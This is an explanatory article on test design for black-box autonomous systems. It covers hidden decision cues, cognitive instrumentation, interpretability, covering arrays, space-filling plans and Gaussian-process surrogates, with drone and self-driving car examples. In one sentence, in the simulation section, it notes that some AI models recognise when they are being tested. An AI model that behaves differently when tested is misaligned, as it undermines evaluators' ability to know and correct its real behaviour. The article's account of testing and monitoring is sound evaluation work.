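The third test matters most because a cue can easily fit old results by chance, and only new runs can show whether it is real. Suppose a tester has eight drives, some good and some bad, and has recorded 200 other conditions with two levels each. If the levels are random, each condition has a 2/2⁸ = 1/128 probability of matching the pattern of failures or its exact opposite. On average, 200/128, or about 1.6, conditions would explain the failures perfectly by chance.

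Both explanations can be true of the same system. If the car treats the ground as an edge only when it rises by more than 3 cm, it uses a hidden cue and responds to it abruptly. A tester who has discovered that the rise matters still has to find the threshold.

Porter and colleagues therefore want testers to look for behaviour that nobody predicted, whether good or bad. An unexpected success, like an unexpected failure, shows that the tester has misunderstood the system, while operators can work around a fault they can predict. This is sensible advice for learning how a system works, but a tester with few runs left before deployment may still have to give priority to dangerous failures, because they do more harm than unexplained successes.

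### Repeats that are not repeats

A hidden factor can show up as scatter rather than a jump. Suppose a mast casts a shadow across the drone's landing pad on half of the flights. The drone misses the centre by 9 m when the shadow is there and by 1 m when it is not, but the tester records "calm, bright" in both cases. The average error is 5 m and the standard deviation is 4 m, although no landing misses by close to 5 m. With more flights, the tester could estimate this average more precisely, but it would still not predict the error at a site without a mast, which would be 1 m.

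Porter and colleagues explain why such cases are common. A person's description of a situation merges many inputs that the system treats separately. Two landings that look identical to the tester differ in almost every pixel of the camera image. Deterministic software, which always gives the same output for exactly the same input, can therefore appear random to someone who describes its inputs in words. They conclude that people cannot record test conditions well enough by hand, so the system must record its own inputs.

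The tester can feed the recorded images from one landing through the software ten times. If the results are identical but ten real landings vary, the variation comes from the machinery or from conditions missing from the test plan, not from chance within the software. The ten replays provide no more evidence about the drone's performance than one.

Replaying recorded data cannot fully test a system whose actions change what it sees. A drone that cannot identify an object may fly closer for a better view, but a recording contains only the images from the original flight. Recordings from another sensor can also mislead testers, because a neural network may respond to differences in resolution or data format that a person would ignore.

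### Closed software, new versions and unproven simulations

Sometimes the developer can see inside a system but the tester cannot. Porter and colleagues had encountered military programmes that, to protect their algorithms, refused both to explain how their systems made decisions and to let testers attach recording equipment. They want the government to acquire rights to the decision software and its data, but expect developers to resist. Five years later, the Department of Defense still reported that vendors held key data that independent testers could not obtain or duplicate. Vendors also invent their own data labels and tools without making clear how they work.

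A new version of a system can invalidate what testers learned from the old one. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems lists rapid configuration changes, opacity and sensitivity to small changes in input among the reasons testers cannot easily generalise from particular results. Retraining can change the cue that a network relies on without changing its results on the old tests. If a car switched from relying on the rise in the ground to relying on the colour of the kerb, it would still pass every test on kerbed streets, but it would fail on different roads than before.

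Systems that keep learning in service change without a new version being released. The guidebook on autonomous systems describes a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces, which could make it perform worse on other brown ground. Test results describe such a system only as it was when tested. Porter and colleagues advised the military not to pursue such systems for now. They prefer to save new experiences, check the data, retrain the system at intervals and test it again before release.

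Simulation lets testers try many conditions cheaply, but validating the simulation becomes circular when the system is a black box. No simulation reproduces everything, so testers check that it represents the factors that matter, and with a black box they do not yet know which factors those are. If the simulated roads all have kerbs, the cliff car passes. If a programmer draws the road and its surroundings as one flat surface, the same car fails on streets that it would handle in reality. Live tests could reveal the missing factor, but they are expensive, and testers usually rely on simulation to show that a system is safe enough to test live.

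Some military programmes have tried to avoid the problem of unlisted features by scanning an entire test range with lidar and reproducing it in detail. The reproduction includes features that nobody thought to list, but only those found on that range. Some AI models can also recognise when they are being tested, so being tested is itself a factor, and it stays the same in every test run.

### Building a model of the decisions

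Porter and colleagues' main remedy is to find out what drives the system's decisions before measuring its performance. They want testers to have a decision model, which describes what information changes the system's choices and how. The model need not be complete, but it must predict decisions well enough to show which factors a test plan should vary.

When a system follows explicit rules, testers can work out from its design how the inputs affect the outputs, although a long list of rules can leave gaps that nobody notices. With a neural network, testers have to infer this relationship from data by changing the inputs systematically and recording how the outputs respond. That takes many labelled examples, which are also needed for training.

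Next, an expert makes a quick judgement of the strategy, because showing that it will fail takes much less evidence than showing that it will work. If the data suggest that a car finds the edge of the road by its painted lines, the expert can predict trouble on a dirt road without further test runs.

A model that survives this stage has to make predictions that could turn out wrong. Suppose the tester has two candidates for the cliff car, one in which it responds to the rise in the ground and one in which it responds to a change of colour:

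| Edge of the road | Prediction if the car uses the rise | Prediction if it uses colour |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, different colour | stays on the road | stays on the road |
| Flat, different colour | drives off | stays on the road |
| Raised, same colour | stays on the road | drives off |
| Flat, same colour | drives off | drives off |

A success on a kerb of a different colour is equally likely under both models, so a thousand such runs would not help to choose between them. If the correct model predicts each run with a probability of 90%, the car has a 90% chance of driving off at a flat edge of a different colour under the first model and a 10% chance under the second. One such run therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by 9, and two independent runs with that result multiply them by 81.

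Statisticians have design criteria for choosing such runs. Porter and colleagues mention Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the Akaike information criterion, which scores models by their fit and their number of coefficients. This is still design of experiments, but the aim is to choose between explanations rather than to estimate effects precisely. Running all four combinations can also reveal that the car needs both cues, or that either one is enough.

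The approach has limits that more runs do not remove. Both candidate models may be wrong, and the tester can compare only models that somebody has proposed. An unexpected result may also come from a failed sensor rather than an error in the model. The model has to be simple enough for people to use, but computer vision networks can have hundreds of millions of parameters. A simple model of such a network may predict its usual behaviour well but omit the small regions where that behaviour changes abruptly. In 2020 several of the statistical methods were still in development, so parts of the procedure still needed research.

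### Modules and growing chains

Designers can make testing easier by dividing the system into modules that pass meaningful information to one another. In Porter and colleagues' example, one network turns image pixels into edges, the next joins the edges into corners, and later modules assemble shapes and recognise objects. Each network remains a black box, but the tester knows what goes in and what should come out, and can feed in artificial values from the whole input range.

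Testing each module separately is not enough. If five modules in a row are each right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, the chain is right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ = 0.904). The actual figure may be higher or lower, because a later module may correct an earlier error or amplify it. Porter and colleagues therefore propose testing progressively longer chains, built both forward from the first module and backward from the last. A fault that first appears when testers add a module must involve that module or its connection to the rest.

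This is more like searching for the source of an error than running a factorial plan. It suits systems in which information flows mainly in one direction. Feedback between modules makes the source harder to identify, and the artificial inputs may lack the odd combinations that the real modules produce. Modular systems can also perform worse, since designers often find a single large network easier to optimise.

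### Recording what happens inside

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian crossing a road at night. Sparrow and colleagues, writing while the investigation was still open, listed several possible explanations. The software might have taken the pedestrian for a harmless object such as a plastic bag, or misjudged her position relative to the road. It might have identified her correctly but calculated that she would be out of the way in time. Or it might have recognised the danger but left the response to the driver because it raised so many false alarms. An outside observer would see the car fail to stop in every case, but each explanation calls for a different remedy.

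Mission results and black-box tests alone cannot establish that a system's decisions are dependable. Testers need records of what the system perceived, what it inferred and which action it selected. Military testers call this kind of recording cognitive instrumentation. The records can also show that the system lacked information it needed. For example, a car that brakes badly on ice may process its data correctly but have no temperature data.

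Internal records can restore some of the gradual change that a factorial plan relies on. In the example of the pad and the roof, the pad's score led by 0.04, and each lux of lost light reduced the lead by 0.02. A tester who records only the landing point sees good landings at the original light level and at 1 lux less, and has no warning of the twenty-metre error to come. Recording the scores as well would show the lead shrinking from 0.04 to 0.02, and the tester could predict that it will vanish after a loss of 2 lux. This prediction works because the lead falls in a straight line. It may not do so in real networks, but two or three more measurements would show whether it does.

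In its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends cognitive instrumentation but calls it an emerging solution for which resources are lacking. The Department expects it to add cost and complexity, and warns that the volume of data may be overwhelming. The data may also be hard to interpret. In a modular system, the obvious places to record are between modules, but within a large neural network it is unclear which of the many internal values matter. The system's picture of the world may also not resemble a person's, so a tester cannot always compare it directly with the facts.

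### How far interpretability methods help

Interpretability research tries to close this gap by explaining in human terms what a network responds to. The best-known tools for images are saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. If a map highlighted the tablecloth instead of the cup, the robot's tester would have good reason to cross cup and tablecloth as factors in the test plan.

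*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) notes that such maps may fail basic sanity checks or change when the input changes slightly. It also notes that networks may use features that people cannot notice, which a tester could not list as factors even with a correct map. The paper's method searches for small regions of an image that change the network's decision when altered, then trains the network on the altered images. Such a region gives a tester stronger evidence than a region highlighted by a map, because altering it has actually changed the output.

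A tester also cannot look for a shortcut in just one part of the network. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares image networks trained on data with and without a misleading cue, and estimates how much each layer contributes to the loss of accuracy on clean test data. The shortcut was spread through the whole network. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the cue, and deep layers mostly by losing the features that should have mattered. The paper recommends adapting layer-by-layer remedies to the data and the type of network, which suggests that a tester cannot rely on one standard check for every system.

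Some methods try to separate the useful features from the misleading ones inside the network. As *Shortcut Invariance* points out, they often need labels that identify the misleading feature, so somebody must already know what it is. Others assume that the two kinds of feature can be cleanly separated, which is rarely true. Methods that reconstruct a network's reasoning from its parameters need access to them, which a supplier may refuse.

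For test design, interpretability is therefore more useful for suggesting factors than for ruling them out. If an explanation suggests that the network relies on a feature it should not, the tester can vary that feature in a few crossed runs to check. The network may still depend on features missing from the explanation, even when the explanation shows nothing suspicious.

### The 2025 guidebook on black-box components

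The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems has a separate section on black-box components. It gives the example of a vehicle that may stop whenever it perceives a certain shade of red, because its vision network has learned to recognise stop signs by colour alone. According to the guidebook, the patterns a network uses depend on its training data as well as on its code and design. Training data are finite, and representative data are hard to obtain, especially for combat against a foreign adversary. Large conventional programs can be almost as hard to analyse as neural networks.

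The risks it lists include unknown performance in untested situations, poorly described operating limits and a reduced ability to generate suitable test cases by sampling. The factorial tester faces a specific case of the last risk, since a sample of conditions is useful only if it varies the conditions that matter.

The section recommends ten methods, which do different jobs:

| Purpose | Recommended methods |
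|---|---|
| Make the parts and their decisions visible | open system architecture, cognitive instrumentation |
| Measure performance and keep measuring it | AI model testing, continuous testing, testing after acceptance, tests that combine live and simulated elements |
| Look for failures | adversarial testing, automated search for outliers and boundaries |
| Combine the evidence into an argument | assurance cases |
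| Limit the harm when the system goes wrong | runtime assurance |

The guidebook does not include statistical test design among them, but it does recommend it for the related problem of test coverage, and names black-box components as one cause of that problem. This is reasonable because a statistical plan can spread runs efficiently over the listed factors but cannot show that the list includes the shade of red.

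Runtime assurance is the only one of the ten that can prevent harm without anyone understanding the black box. The hard part is then defining when the monitor should intervene. The guidebook calls it a significant challenge to determine a safety boundary in many dimensions and check it in real time. The monitor also needs information that does not share the system's blind spot. If the monitor and the car both located the edge of the road by a rise in the ground, the monitor would not stop the car at the cliff.

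## Does covering every combination of a few factors solve the problem?

Testers do not need to measure each factor's effect if they only want to know whether some combination of conditions makes a system fail. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a medical device that failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. One test in which both conditions hold is enough to find this fault.

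In combinatorial testing, the tester chooses a small number *t* and makes sure that every combination of levels of any *t* factors occurs in at least one test. If a combination of levels of *t* or fewer factors always causes a failure, at least one test must fail. Kuhn and Reilly (2002) describe the method as design of experiments applied to software, but its aim is to try every small combination rather than to estimate effects.

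### Ten factors in six tests

A set of tests with this property is a covering array of strength *t*. This one has strength 2 and ten factors, each either on (1) or off (0):

| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
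| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Six tests can cover all four on/off combinations for every pair of ten factors. Each factor is on in test 1 and in two of the other five tests, and no two factors share the same two. Five tests form ten pairs, so the plan has room for ten factors. Any two factors are both on in test 1. Because their pairs of tests differ, each is on in some test where the other is off. At least one of them is on in at most four of tests 2 to 6, so both are off in at least one. *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (Choi, Kim and Oh, 2011) gives the general rule, which mathematicians proved in the 1970s. Seven tests can cover all pairs of up to 15 on/off factors, eight can cover up to 35, and ten can cover up to 126.

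*Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a NIST guide by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), shows an array of 13 tests that covers every combination of settings for any three of ten on/off factors. Testing every combination of all ten factors would take 1,024 tests. Twelve tests are enough to cover the triples, because Choi and colleagues discuss a 12-test array for 11 factors, and the tester can drop one factor from it. Fewer than twelve cannot work, because the tests with factor 1 on must cover every combination of settings for any two of the other nine factors, which takes at least six tests, and the tests with factor 1 off must do the same.

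The twelve-run Plackett–Burman plan also has this property, since any three of its eleven columns contain all eight combinations. A tester who uses its runs only to look for failures does not have to assume that interactions are negligible, but learns less about the cause of any failure. Suppose only test 2 in the table above fails. Of its 45 pairs of settings, 30 also occur in tests that passed, so none of those can be the cause by itself. The other 15 pairs remain possible causes, as do many larger combinations.

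### Why more factors cost little and more levels cost a lot

Any *t* factors with *v* levels each have *v*^*t* combinations. Each test covers only one of them, so covering them all takes at least *v*^*t* tests. Adding more factors increases the number of tests only a little, because each test covers one combination from every group of *t* factors. For example, a single test of ten factors covers 45 pairs and 120 triples.

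Random tests show how the number grows. A random test contains a given combination with probability 1/*v*^*t*, so *N* random tests all miss it with a probability of roughly exp(−*N*/*v*^*t*). For *k* factors, there are C(*k*, *t*) × *v*^*t* combinations to cover, where C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* of them. The expected number of missing combinations falls below one when

N ≈ v^t × ln(C(k, t) × v^t)

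At that point, at least one set of *N* tests must cover every *t*-factor combination. C(*k*, *t*) grows roughly as *k*^*t*, so its logarithm grows as *t* ln *k*. For triples of on/off factors, doubling the number of factors therefore adds about 8 × 3 × 0.69 = 17 tests, whether it goes from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

Carefully built arrays are smaller than random ones. The guide by Kuhn and colleagues gives 33 tests that cover all triples of 34 on/off factors, which have 17 billion combinations. Hiess and Kampel (2025) proved in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* that the minimum for 17 to 20 such factors is 18 tests. Mathematicians had known of an array that size for decades but could not rule out 17 tests. The proof needed a computer search that ran for almost 512 days, and the general problem of finding the smallest array remains unsolved.

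The term *v*^*t* makes extra levels and higher strengths expensive. These are the minimum numbers of tests, and real arrays are usually larger:

| Levels per factor | Pairs | Triples | Groups of four | Groups of five | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| 6 | 36 | 216 | 1,296 | 7,776 | 46,656 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

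For twenty factors with ten levels each, *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) cites a tool that covers all pairs of levels in 180 tests. The paper estimates that covering all groups of four would take 20,000 tests. A simulator that runs one landing a minute would finish the 20,000 tests in about two weeks, but a field team with real drones could not.

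### How a program builds an array

Testers usually let a program build the array. *IPOG*, by Lei, Kacker and colleagues, describes a widely used method that adds one factor at a time. In its example, three factors have two levels and a fourth has three, and the array must cover all triples.

The program starts with all eight combinations of the first three factors. The fourth factor creates 36 new triples to cover. In the first step, called horizontal growth, the program adds a level of the fourth factor to each of the eight tests, choosing the level that covers the most uncovered triples. In the fourth test, for instance, level 0 covers three uncovered triples and level 1 only two, because an earlier test already covers one of its three triples. The eight extended tests cover 24 of the 36 triples.

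In the second step, vertical growth, the program adds tests to cover the remaining 12 triples. If a factor's level does not matter yet in a new test, the program leaves it open and sets it later if that covers another missing triple. Six more tests are enough, for a total of 14, compared with 24 for the full plan.

The method is greedy, meaning that it takes the best immediate choice and never revises it, so it may not find the smallest array. Here 12 tests would be enough. The eight combinations of the first three factors split into two half fractions of four, each containing all pairs of levels. The tester can run one half with level 0 of the fourth factor, the other with level 1, and either with level 2. The greedy method needs only two more tests, and it works with any mixture of levels.

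### How many conditions does a failure need?

The argument for stopping at a small *t* is empirical. Researchers went through records of software failures and counted how many conditions had to hold together to trigger each one. The guide by Kuhn and colleagues brings together six such studies. The table shows the percentage of failures that needed at most the given number of conditions:

| Software | 1 condition | 2 conditions | 3 conditions | 4 conditions | 5 conditions | 6 conditions |
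|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

The medical data come from fifteen years of US recalls, the browser is Mozilla, and the server is Apache. The NASA figures cover 329 error reports from the development of a scientific database. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* notes that experimenters planted the errors in the collision-avoidance software, while those in the other five systems arose naturally.

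No failure needed more than six conditions to trigger it, but tests covering all pairs of conditions would have missed 3% to 47% of the failures, depending on the system. NIST's *How can testing be "effectively exhaustive"?* concludes that tests covering all combinations of four to six factors can give very strong assurance, but not a guarantee.

These records include only failures that somebody noticed and could explain. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough information to count the conditions. Simple failures are also easier to notice because they occur more often. If each condition is independently present half the time, a failure that needs two conditions occurs in one use out of four, while a failure that needs ten occurs in one out of 1,024. Reports would therefore contain mostly simple failures even if the software had as many complex ones.

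Other evidence partly answers this objection. NIST cites several studies in which testing four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing had found. Exhaustive tests do not depend on what users report, but they are possible only for small programs or small sets of inputs. The Mozilla and Apache counts may even be too high, because the researchers made conservative assumptions when a report did not show which conditions were necessary.

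A plausible reason for the pattern is that a program usually fails in a particular branch of its code, and most branches depend on few variables. Among 7,685 branching expressions in aircraft software, 74% used one variable and 98% used three or fewer, although one used nineteen.

The 2004 study by Kuhn and colleagues also reports results for an early autonomous system, the Remote Agent, which planned operations on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Tests of all pairs found over 80% of the faults that made the software produce an incorrect plan or no plan at all, but only about half of the faults in its planning engine and interfaces. The testers did not investigate how many conditions it took to trigger each remaining fault.

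### From branches to neural networks

None of the six studies is about learned software, and the explanation based on branches does not apply to neural networks. A network sums contributions from many inputs, so a failure may need many small contributions at once.

Suppose the drone's network scores the landing pad 0.075 higher than a nearby roof. Ten adverse conditions, such as dim light, rain or a worn marking, each reduce this lead by 0.01. The drone chooses the roof when at least eight of them are present, which happens in 56 of the 1,024 combinations. Swapping on and off throughout the six-test array above still covers all pairs, but the first test then contains no adverse conditions and each of the others contains six, so the drone lands on the pad in every test.

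This failure needs eight conditions, although the factors do not interact in their effect on the lead. A tester who can record the scores could estimate all ten effects from the twelve Plackett–Burman runs and predict the failure exactly. The number of conditions needed to trigger a failure is therefore not the same as the order of a statistical interaction. A learned system can have both faults that a few conditions trigger abruptly, which suit covering arrays, and faults that arise when many small effects add up, which suit factorial plans.

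NIST's *Autonomous Systems* nevertheless extends the rule to self-driving cars. It cites a fatal crash in autonomous mode caused by a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, and the truck's height and angle relative to the car. It argues that testing all groups of five to seven factors can provide high assurance.

The crash shows that a few factors can be enough to describe a driving failure, but investigators wrote that description afterwards. To cover the combination, a tester would have had to list all four factors beforehand and choose suitable heights and angles. One crash is also weak evidence of how many conditions other failures need. NIST calls testing systems with neural networks an unsolved problem, so its recommendation is a reasonable hypothesis for these systems rather than an established result.

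### What a covering array still takes for granted

For factors without intermediate levels, a covering array does not require a smooth response. The response can jump from one combination to the next, and high-order interactions can be as large as main effects.

With continuous factors, the choice of levels is still a problem. Testers divide the range into intervals and assume that the system behaves the same way throughout each one. In the medical device, the boundary was at 2.2 litres per minute, so a tester who used 3 and 10 litres per minute as the two levels would never have triggered the failure, even with a full factorial plan. Such a plan would also have missed the glare failure described earlier, which depended on only two factors but lay between the tested levels. Adding levels helps, but going from two to ten per factor raises the minimum number of tests needed to cover all triples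 from 8 to 1,000.

Random behaviour also requires many more runs. If a combination of three conditions causes a failure only 10% of the time, the tester needs 29 runs with that combination for a 95% chance of seeing it fail (0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05). Some three-condition combinations occur only once in the twelve-test array, so the tester needs 29 arrays, or 348 runs. Assigning the factors to different columns each time is better than repeating the same twelve tests, because the new tests also include new combinations of four or more conditions. If the failure rate is 1%, each three-condition combination needs 299 runs. Each run covers only one of the eight combinations of any three factors, so any plan needs at least 8 × 299 = 2,392 runs, more than twice the 1,024 in the full plan for ten factors.

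Random behaviour also makes the causes of failures harder to find. In a deterministic system, a pair of settings that occurs in a passing test cannot be enough to cause a failure on its own. If failures are random, a pass doesn't rule out any pair.

One condition can also hide a fault that other conditions cause. Suppose a drone fails in dim light with a heavy payload, but aborts the landing whenever the wind is strong. If the only test with dim light and a heavy payload also has strong wind, it won't reveal the fault. The tester then needs to cover combinations of three factors to find a fault that seems to involve only two.

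Kuhn and colleagues warned in 2004 that covering arrays may be less effective for software whose failures depend on the order of events. Their later guide includes sequence-covering arrays, in which any *t* events occur in every possible order. Two tests, one sequence and its reverse, are enough to cover all pairs of events. These arrays control the order of events but not the time between them, and a drone that reacts to another drone can change the sequence during the test.

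Finally, testers have to recognise a failure when it occurs, a difficulty known in software testing as the oracle problem. Crashes are easy to detect, and programmers can insert checks that report impossible values. In tests of smart cards, such checks found 80% to 90% of errors. A drone that lands safely after choosing a needlessly risky route may pass these checks, so the tester needs a separate rule for judging the route.

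The list of factors must also be complete. A covering array of strength six over weather and traffic factors will not systematically vary the shade of red that makes a black-box vehicle stop.

### Dense tests for parts, sparse tests for the whole

With several machines, a single covering array for the whole system would need factors for every component of every machine. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) proposes testing in layers instead. Components are cheap to test, often by a script, so testers can run full or fractional factorial plans on them. As they join components into larger units, they use covering arrays to look for faulty interactions. Tests of the complete system are expensive, so they run only a few and choose each one based on earlier results.

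Their example is an imaginary network of satellites that watches shipping. Testers first examine the central control algorithm in simulation, using a high-strength covering array. Its factors include the type, size, location and country of origin of ships, and the testers insert unusual traffic into historical shipping data. They use the results to pick scenarios for testing a complete satellite on the ground with simulated sensor inputs. After launch, human operators work with the whole network. Few people are qualified to do this, so each team handles several scenarios, which lets testers separate differences between teams from differences between scenarios.

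The framework also includes testing after deployment, because learning, damage or new software can change the satellites. Results from operation guide the next round of development.

Identical machines can lead to duplicate tests. If two satellites of the same design swap positions, the network is unchanged, but an ordinary covering array treats the two arrangements as different. Ten identical satellites can fill ten positions in 3.6 million equivalent ways. Lanus and colleagues suggest that testers might avoid the duplicates by imposing an order on interchangeable factors, but leave this for future research.

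Dense testing at the bottom is a sensible use of a limited budget because it removes simple faults before the expensive tests begin. But emergent failures may appear only in the complete system, which gets the fewest tests. For the four drones that block one another at a crossing, the tester could treat each drone's presence as an on/off factor. Eight of the sixteen combinations can cover all triples, and so can the other eight, but only one of these two sets includes the test with all four drones.

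The proposal includes no test data. Lanus and colleagues themselves ask whether low-level test results can predict mission success, and the value of the layered approach depends heavily on the answer.

### Arrays and coverage for driving systems

Testers of self-driving cars already have millions of kilometres of driving data, so they can also use combination coverage to evaluate tests they did not design. NIST offers a tool that measures how many of the possible *t*-way combinations occur in a set of tests or data and lists the missing ones. The tool needs only the inputs, so it works for neural networks, for which the usual measures of how much code the tests executed are not very informative.

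Suppose a data set describes each drive by ten two-level factors and includes every combination except those with both snow and darkness. It covers 179 of the 180 possible pairs of factor levels, or 99.4%. The missing pair also rules out 16 of the 960 triples, which leaves 98.3% covered. Both percentages are high even though the car has never driven through snow at night. The list of missing combinations is therefore more useful than the percentage, but a tester still has to decide which ones matter.

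NIST also collects studies that apply the method to driving. In 2020, Gladisch and colleagues used combinations of environmental features to find gaps in image data sets and decide which images to collect next. Tuncali and colleagues combined covering arrays, which handle discrete factors, with an automated search for scenarios in which the car breaks a requirement. Combining the two avoids reducing every speed and distance to a few levels.

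In 2023, Klück and colleagues directly compared three methods of finding faults in automated driving functions. Combinatorial testing at strength 3 could find all the types of fault they had listed. Random testing and search-based testing, which uses earlier results to look for worse scenarios, also revealed faulty behaviour but did not find every listed type in every experiment. The result supports covering arrays for finding several kinds of fault, but it does not show that three factors are enough for faults outside the list. All three methods also depended on a suitable model of the car's surroundings.

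## Do plans that spread out or adapt find what factorial plans miss?

A covering array tests each continuous factor at a few fixed levels, so it can miss a failure between those levels, as a factorial plan can. Space-filling plans reduce this risk by giving every run a new value of every factor. Adaptive plans use the results so far to choose the next run. Both can find failures that factorial plans miss, but they become much less effective when many factors matter at once.

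### Spreading the runs out

The best-known space-filling plan is the Latin hypercube. To build one with five runs, the tester divides the range of each factor into five equal slices and uses each slice exactly once. With wind from 0 to 10 m/s and light from 0 to 100 lux, a random shuffle of the light levels might give this plan:

| Run | Wind | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 m/s | 30 lux |
| 2 | 3 m/s | 90 lux |
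| 3 | 5 m/s | 50 lux |
| 4 | 7 m/s | 10 lux |
| 5 | 9 m/s | 70 lux |

If light turns out not to matter, the tester still has results for five wind levels. A full factorial plan with three levels per factor takes nine runs but covers only three wind levels.

The glare failure described earlier occurs only when factor 1 is between 0.2 and 0.4 of its range and factor 2 is above 0.6. All nine runs of the three-level plan miss it. In a nine-run Latin hypercube, two runs always have factor 1 in that band (at 0.28 and 0.39), and four of the nine values of factor 2 are above 0.6. If the factor 2 values are shuffled at random, the plan has a 72% chance of hitting the failure at least once (1 − 5/9 × 4/8). Nine runs at random settings would have a 53% chance.

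An unlucky shuffle can put the light levels in the same order as the winds. All the runs then lie on a diagonal, and the effects of wind and light are aliased. Software avoids this by comparing many shuffles and keeping the best one, for instance the one with the largest minimum distance between any two runs. With both factors scaled from 0 to 1, the minimum distance is 0.45 for the plan in the table and 0.28 for the diagonal.

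A maximum projection plan uses a stricter criterion. For every pair of runs, the program calculates

1 / [(difference in factor 1)² × (difference in factor 2)² × …]

and looks for the plan with the lowest average. The plan in the table scores 92 and the diagonal 264. Two runs with the same value of any factor make the average infinite, so every full factorial plan with two or more factors gets the worst possible score. The criterion keeps the runs apart in every subset of the factors, which helps when the tester does not know which factors matter.

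A space-filling plan rarely repeats a setting, which is a drawback when results vary randomly. Van der Meer, Steinbrink and colleagues (2019), in *Design of Experiments aided Holistic Testing of Cyber-Physical Energy Systems*, point out that most such plans come from work with deterministic software and largely neglect random variation. In outdoor landings, a large difference between two neighbouring runs could come from a sudden change in the system's behaviour or from a gust, and the tester needs repeats to tell which. Van der Meer and colleagues advise choosing a plan by how many runs are feasible, because a complex simulation may allow fewer runs than an automated hardware test.

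With more factors, the runs also end up far apart. If 1,000 runs share the factor space equally, each one represents a cube with these sides:

| Factors | Side of the cube, as a share of each factor's range |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 71% |

With ten factors, dividing the test space into boxes half as wide, with one run in each, takes 1,024 times as many runs. Random settings also rarely fall near the centre. On average, only one in 1,024 has all ten factors in the middle half of their ranges.

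This matters less if the failure depends on only a few factors. The glare region covers 8% of the square formed by its two factors, so about 80 of 1,000 runs would hit it even if the plan varied eight other factors. But if a failure occurs only when all ten factors are in the upper half of their ranges, 1,000 random runs have only a 62% chance of finding it. A space-filling plan therefore still depends on effect sparsity, even though it does not need the response to follow a polynomial.

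### Predicting between the runs

A space-filling plan has no equation of its own for predicting the response between runs. Testers usually fit a surrogate model, a cheap statistical model that predicts the results of tests they have not run. A common choice is the Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby settings give similar responses. In one standard version, the correlation between the responses at two settings a distance *h* apart is

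exp(−h²/ℓ²)

where ℓ is the length scale. The fitting program chooses the ℓ that makes the observed results most probable. The prediction at a new setting is then a weighted combination of the results, with the largest weights usually on the nearest runs. Its uncertainty is zero at the runs themselves (if the results have no scatter) and grows with distance from them.

Suppose the drone misses its pad by 1 m in winds up to 5.5 m/s and by 9 m in anything stronger. The tester flies at 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 m/s and records errors of 1, 1, 1, 9 and 9 m. With a baseline of 5 m, the best fit has a length scale of about 2.8 m/s. The model then gives a correlation of 0.88 for winds 1 m/s apart, 0.46 for neighbouring runs and 0.04 for runs 5 m/s apart. Halfway between runs, it predicts:

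| Wind | Predicted error | 95% range | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 m/s | 0.2 m | −1.3 to 1.7 m | 1 m |
| 6.25 m/s | 4.8 m | 3.3 to 6.3 m | 9 m |

The model replaces the jump with a slope, so at 6.25 m/s it predicts an error that the drone never makes. In the calm range, where the true error is constant, the slope makes the prediction dip below 1 m.

The standard deviation is also misleading. It is 0.76 m at both winds, although the prediction is less than a metre off at one and more than five standard deviations off at the other. Gramacy and Lee (2007), in *Bayesian Treed Gaussian Process Models with an Application to Computer Modeling*, explain that the uncertainty in this kind of model depends on where the runs are and on one global measure of error. The results of nearby runs do not affect it directly, so the uncertainty is no larger at the jump than in an equally wide gap elsewhere.

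More runs would not fully solve this, because the single length scale has to fit both the jump and the flat stretches. Gramacy and Lee show the effect in measurements of a motorcyclist's head in the moments after an impact. The readings are steady at first and then vary widely. A single Gaussian process fitted to all of them overestimated the uncertainty in the steady part and added wiggles there.

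### Models built for jumps

To fix this, Gramacy and Lee divide the factor space into regions and fit a separate Gaussian process in each. A tree of yes-or-no questions defines the regions, such as whether the wind is above 6 m/s and, if so, whether the light is below 40 lux. No single tree is certain to be right, so the program tries many and averages their predictions, giving more weight to trees that fit the data better. The averaged prediction can jump where the trees put a boundary in the same place, and it becomes more uncertain where they put the boundary in different places.

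The method favours small trees. With the default settings, the prior probability of a split is 50% for the whole space, 12.5% for each resulting part, and about 6% for each part produced by splitting one of those. The data can outweigh these priors. On the motorcycle measurements, the program produced about three regions.

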